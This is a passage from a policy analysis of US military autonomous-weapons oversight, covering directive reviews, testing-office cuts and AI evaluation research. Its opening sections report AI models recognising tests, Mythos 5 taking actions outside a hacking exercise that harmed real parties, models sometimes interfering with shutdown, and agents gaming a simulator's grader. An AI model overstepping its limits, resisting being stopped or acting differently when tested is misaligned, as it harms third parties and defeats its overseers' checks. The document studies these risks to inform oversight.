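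In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four advanced models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This is evidence in the models' favor, but the models could distinguish evaluations from real use, which leaves some doubt about what they would do outside a test. AISI has built a tool that imitates realistic working conditions to make tests harder to distinguish from real use.

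### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

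Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the exercise in a fully simulated setting. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. But it also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This is evidence against the view that the model was confused but had harmless aims. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prone to this behaviour.

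A military agent could make the same mistake if it took a live mission for an exercise. Armed forces train on the equipment they fight with, and the directive asks for trials under realistic conditions. Realism makes it harder for a model to spot a test, but it also makes a real mission look more like a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. For Pentagon testers, this would mean recording an attack on a simulated harbor radar as a serious result, even if the agent had written that the harbor didn't exist.

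The governable principle also relies on people being able to disengage a system. In experiments, language models have usually not interfered with being stopped, but sometimes they have.

### Which military systems resemble the test subjects

None of these experiments involved a weapon. The systems played games, wrote code or answered questions, and the researchers usually chose settings where a wrong goal would be visible. The experiments therefore show that trained systems can competently pursue unintended goals, but not how often this happens when engineers are building a product and trying to avoid it.

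Many weapons are also unlikely to acquire goals of any kind in training. If only the image-labeling part of Horowitz's future missile were trained, for example, that part could not seek reward or recognize a test. It could still learn the wrong cue, as the maze player did when it followed color instead of shape. A seeker that recognized enemy trucks by their paint might select a civilian truck of the same color, but investigators would reasonably call that a misidentification.

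Small models can have the problem too. The players in CoinRun and the mazes were fairly simple networks that took in an image and chose a move, and they had no language with which to reason about their aims. They are closer to a guidance system than to a chatbot. Like the radar-hunting aircraft, they were trained with rewards for a series of actions, and that kind of training seems a better warning sign than a model's size.

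| Military system | Closest test subjects | Findings most likely to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Missile seeker that only labels images | The maze player that chose color over shape | Reliance on the wrong cue |
| Aircraft that learned by reinforcement learning to search, route and attack | Players of CoinRun and the maze games | Wrong goal in a new setting, with skill intact |
| Language-model agent that does planning or staff work in several steps | o3, Claude and the retrained language models | Reward-seeking, recognition of tests, side effects of retraining |
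| Planned software that assigns targets to many drones | Depends on whether it uses a language model or a smaller trained planner | Those of either of the two rows above |

The second row may apply to few or no American weapons today. The third describes agents like those the department already uses, but the directive covers them only if they are part of a weapon system. So the newest and most worrying experiments mostly involve software that the directive's testing rules don't cover. The evidence closest to weapons comes from simple games.

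This could change in the fourth row. If companies build drone-coordination software on language models, a single system could have both the weaknesses in the second row and those in the third. It might learn the wrong targets in a simulator, score well because it had learned what the simulator's grader counted, and behave more carefully whenever it recognized an exercise.

The Pentagon could narrow the uncertainty about the second row with a simulated experiment. Engineers could train several copies of a radar-hunting agent, with civilian transmitters in 0%, 2% or 20% of each copy's practice missions. They could then test all the copies on a simulated coast with a harbor and record which radars they attacked. If the copies trained without civilian transmitters attacked the harbor's radars while correctly labeling them civilian, the CoinRun result would carry over to a system much closer to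 a weapon. If those copies did not attack them, that would be good evidence that the problem is smaller for such systems than the game experiments suggest.

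## How reviews, waivers and testing have worked in practice

Someone in the Pentagon would have to order an experiment like that and act on the result, most likely the officials who carry out the directive's senior reviews or the office that oversees realistic testing. The public knows very little about the reviews but more about the testing office, where Hegseth eliminated about two-thirds of the civilian posts in 2025.

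### The record of senior reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after Carter issued the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". According to Breaking Defense, this could mean either that no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need a review, or that any program that did had received a waiver.

A third explanation may be that the most advanced projects were still in early research, which Horowitz told reporters in 2023 the directive does not cover. These projects included the Navy's uncrewed ships and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed jets. The first senior review comes only before formal development, and engineers may already have trained much of a weapon's software by then. If the software learned a wrong goal in the laboratory, it would already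 have that goal when the review began.

Scharre pointed to a more ordinary obstacle, which was that the 2012 version required reviews but didn't explain how a program could get one, or even whom to ask. The 2023 version added a flowchart and a permanent working group that helps programs and advises the reviewers. The group's members include representatives of the Pentagon's chief AI officer and of the director of operational test and evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service. That makes it a natural place to ask how engineers trained a weapon, though the public doesn't know whether anyone has asked.

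Officials became less forthcoming after the rewrite. Reporters spent months asking whether any weapon had gone through the new process, and a spokesperson repeatedly declined to discuss particular systems, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). But in August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI said the department had started the process and was applying the new version's rigor. The expert wouldn't give details because they were "not unclassified". This is probably the best public evidence that reviews take place, but it doesn't show how many weapons the department has reviewed or whether any failed.

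The scale of the Pentagon's drone programs is also a poor guide to how many systems need senior review. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched the Replicator initiative in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, but she said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. If operators pick the targets, the drones might not need senior review.

Congress tried to get more information through the defense act for fiscal 2025, which requires an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons, with the first due by December 31, 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024), the report must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, rejected or exempted through a waiver, and those still under review, with dates for the approvals and waivers. The main text must be unclassified, but the department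 may add a classified annex.

No such report appears to be public. The department may have sent one, since the law requires it to inform the defense committees, not the public. No count of waivers is public either, and the separate requirement to tell Congress about each one dates only from the fiscal 2026 act. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

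Even a complete report might reveal little about learned goals, because a weapon's name and approval date don't show whether anyone examined how engineers trained it. To find that out, lawmakers would have to ask for the evidence the reviewers saw.

### Officials who misdescribe the directive

Some people in the military have misunderstood what the directive allows. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that policy required a person to authorize each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong".

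The confusion may have continued after the rewrite. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed Defense Department official who said in June 2026 that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is wrong if it means that a person approves each target, because the directive allows weapons that choose targets without further action by an operator. The official may have meant only that a person decides to launch the weapon.

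These mistakes could affect which weapons get a review. A program manager who believes that policy forbids autonomy may never ask for one, and may instead require an operator to approve each target. That would usually make the weapon semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. Operator approval is a safeguard if the operator has time to think, but it also means that no senior official has to examine how the weapon selects the targets it proposes.

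A manager could also stretch the exemptions. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the 2023 text makes it easier to arm a robot without senior approval. The text exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment. In enemy territory, he argued, almost any weapon could count as defending the vehicle that carries it. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies, has an automatic cannon to protect itself, and wanders near enemy tanks.

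Suppose the robot dog's engineers had rewarded it in training for every threat it destroyed. It might learn to walk toward threats. Each shot would still look like self-defense, and the dog would still qualify for the exemption, even though its engineers wanted it to deliver supplies and avoid fights.

### The testing office after the 2025 cuts

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, which gives the office some independence from the armed services that want to buy the weapons.

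On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, nonessential, nonstatutory functions" that hampered the rapid delivery of weapons, according to The Washington Times (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* says the order limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support.

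GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of posts in the office and the number of weapons programs it oversees, and the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) gives the office's budget.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 89 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, then 45 in January 2026 | Down 49% by January |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 | Down 35% |
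| Budget | $336.1 million for fiscal 2026 | $112.4 million requested for fiscal 2027 | Down 67% |

Some public statements give larger numbers. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), lawmakers cite GAO for a cut from 126 civilian posts to 30. The rows of GAO's table add up to 89 before the cuts, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. The lawmakers also put the budget reduction at almost 80%. The steep drop is in the request for fiscal 2027, which Congress can refuse. Spending was $348.7 million in fiscal 2025, and Congress provided only about 4% less for fiscal 2026.

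Congress's fiscal 2026 act requires the Defense Department to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would add to those duties, according to the Arms Control Association.

In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the testing office explains that it shortened its oversight list by merging some entries and dropping others after checking them against its criteria. One program that left the list was a chemical-agent detector whose development had stabilized. The list's 92 fewer entries therefore don't mean that 92 dangerous weapons escaped testing. Even so, the number of programs per civilian post rose from about 3.0 (265 ÷ 89) to 3.8 (173 ÷ 45). This is only a rough measure of workload, since the posts include administrative staff and exclude military officers.

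GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The officers who follow individual weapons said they had more programs to handle, or programs in fields they didn't know well. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

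In testing for learned goals, the loss of expertise may matter more than the loss of posts, because someone has to think of putting a civilian transmitter on the test range. A specialist in electronic warfare might do so out of habit, because real coasts are full of other people's signals. An officer who has just moved over from testing trucks would be less likely to think of it.

Much of the Pentagon's new equipment is outside the office's oversight anyway. The armed services can use a fast-track route, called the middle tier of acquisition, to field weapons without some of the usual steps. In February 2026, the office's list included 15 of the roughly 110 programs using this route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid certain tests. Programs on the list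 need the director's approval to depart from the manual on testing AI, but the other 95 or so don't. If one of those skipped the manual's hidden test data, its managers might not have to explain why to anyone outside their own service.

The testing office is more optimistic in its annual report. It supports faster fielding, and it wants to collect data earlier and combine stages of testing that different organizations now carry out separately. It also plans to study how recent workforce cuts have affected testing across the department. The office says the workforce needs expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI. Such experts could help uncover a learned goal, although the office doesn't give that as a reason to hire them.

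The same report shows that the office still issues unfavorable findings. In fiscal 2025, it could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and rated only four of them effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to establish a trend, and much of this work predates the cuts. Checking a simulator against reality can reveal what it leaves out, and the office also rejected two planning documents because the programs hadn't set aside enough resources for such checks.

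The office couldn't fully judge 10 of the 28 systems it evaluated, however, because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data. Its work has also become harder for outsiders to follow. By July 31, 2026, the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Senator Warren's office.

Hegseth's reasons for the cuts have some merit, since an office can duplicate others' work and delays in fielding can also lead to deaths. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former defense officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight. According to the lawmakers' letter, however, the department had not provided any analysis to support the reorganization as of May 2026. Without that analysis, it is hard to tell whether the cuts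 removed duplicate work or the only people who would have asked difficult questions.

### The push for speed

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 treats testing partly as an obstacle. It lists test and evaluation, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing, among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", according to Holland & Knight's summary. The monthly board that can waive non-statutory requirements exists to remove these blockers.

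The strategy also makes rapid updates a main criterion for buying AI. Suppliers should let the department deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and officials must report each month on how fast the leading projects deploy AI. One of those projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying it out.

These agents would resemble the language models that recognized tests in experiments. Thirty days is enough time to run thousands of simulated trials, but probably not to find out whether a new model behaves differently when it recognizes a trial. If a new model arrives every few months, testers may have to start again before they have an answer for the previous one.

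Hegseth has also reorganized drone management. In the summer of 2026, he created a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In a September 30 speech, he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to address a buying system that can't keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). In November, he issued guidance to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

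A November 30 memo, which Vincent obtained, set a tight schedule for the new command. Guidance to the forces and instructions on career fields in robotics were due by December 4. Officials were to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by December 31 and nominate a commander by January 7, 2027. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation in time, the secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

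The memo describes the command's mission as leading the department in autonomous warfare, partly by helping to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". In the published accounts, none of these orders assigns anyone to look for goals that a system acquired in training. That omission is unsurprising in a one-page schedule or a memo about buying counter-drone weapons. It is stranger in the January strategy, which deals specifically with AI and sets up metrics, benchmarks and monthly reports for other purposes.

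The reorganization could still help. A single manager for uncrewed systems could require the same check from every program, which would be harder if each service managed its own systems. The new career fields in robotics could eventually produce people who know how trained systems go wrong. But someone would have to assign them this work, and the command's leaders will have many more urgent tasks in its first year.

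### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. The language limits the restrictions a company can place on its military customers. It doesn't address a model that pursues the wrong goal on its own, because nobody chose to use the model that way.

In February 2026, Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run such weapons and couldn't be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained troops do. He didn't oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might eventually prove important for national defense.

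The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it needed to be able to use the models for all lawful purposes. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time. The part OpenAI published allows all lawful uses but bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also cites the January 2023 version of the directive for the requirement that AI in such weapons undergo rigorous verification, validation and testing.

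This gives the directive's testing rules some force in a contract, but it carries over their gaps. The directive doesn't require a person to control every attack, so the restriction on autonomous weapons may forbid less than a casual reader would expect. A test program that never checks for goals the system acquired in training could still count as rigorous under the directive.

Reliability was central to Anthropic's case. A weapon that pursues a wrong goal is unreliable, so Amodei's argument covers the problem, though he didn't single it out. The Pentagon came closer to discussing a model's goals when Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, complained that Anthropic had built its own policy preferences into Claude. He was concerned about values that a company instills on purpose. Goals that arise by accident are a different problem, but testers might look for both in similar ways, by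 putting a model in situations where the suspected goal conflicts with the commander's orders.

In its June statement to NOTUS, the Defense Department placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is a sensible way to assign blame, and it gives commanders a reason to care what their software has learned, but it doesn't give them a way to find out.

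The argument over future weapons can also distract from current uses. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that had been labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. That explanation suggests the mistake came from bad information, as with the trawler, and not from a goal that any system had learned.

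### Would commanders reject a weapon they can't trust?

Horowitz is less worried than many critics about the coming update to the directive because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. One good reason to agree with him is that commanders can lose a battle or their own troops when a weapon fails. Sailors will complain about an uncrewed boat that stalls in every other exercise, whatever the directive requires.

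This works much less well for a learned goal, because commanders can reject only what they notice. Suppose a commander compares two aircraft on a test range with five enemy radars. The first holds back when it is unsure of a signal and destroys four. The second has learned to silence every transmitter and destroys all five. The commander would reasonably prefer the second. If the military uses the first in war instead, it will be for some other reason, such as price.

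Distrust of a weapon protects people, but it often comes after the first accident. The Patriot is a discouraging precedent, because commanders became more cautious only after a crew had shot down the Tornado.

Gallego told NOTUS that he didn't want the department to start implementing policy "without actually thinking about the consequences". His Republican colleague Mike Rounds pointed out that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months. The annual reviews that the president ordered should help keep policy current, as long as the department completes them.

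Speed can improve testing. The January strategy calls for continuous field experiments, with feedback from users within days. Aircraft that fly over many different coasts are more likely to encounter a civilian radar than aircraft that spend a year on one range, and engineers who hear about a problem quickly can start retraining sooner. These benefits depend on using practice warheads and checking which transmitters the aircraft selected, as well as how many they hit.

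A trial with one civilian transmitter might take an afternoon, so the push for speed doesn't have to rule it out. Speed is harder to accept as a reason for the 2025 cuts, because they removed some of the people whose job was to suggest such a trial and to report the result to Congress if the aircraft failed. Horowitz also wants Congress to require by law that people make the decision to use force, so that this doesn't depend on the military's good sense alone.
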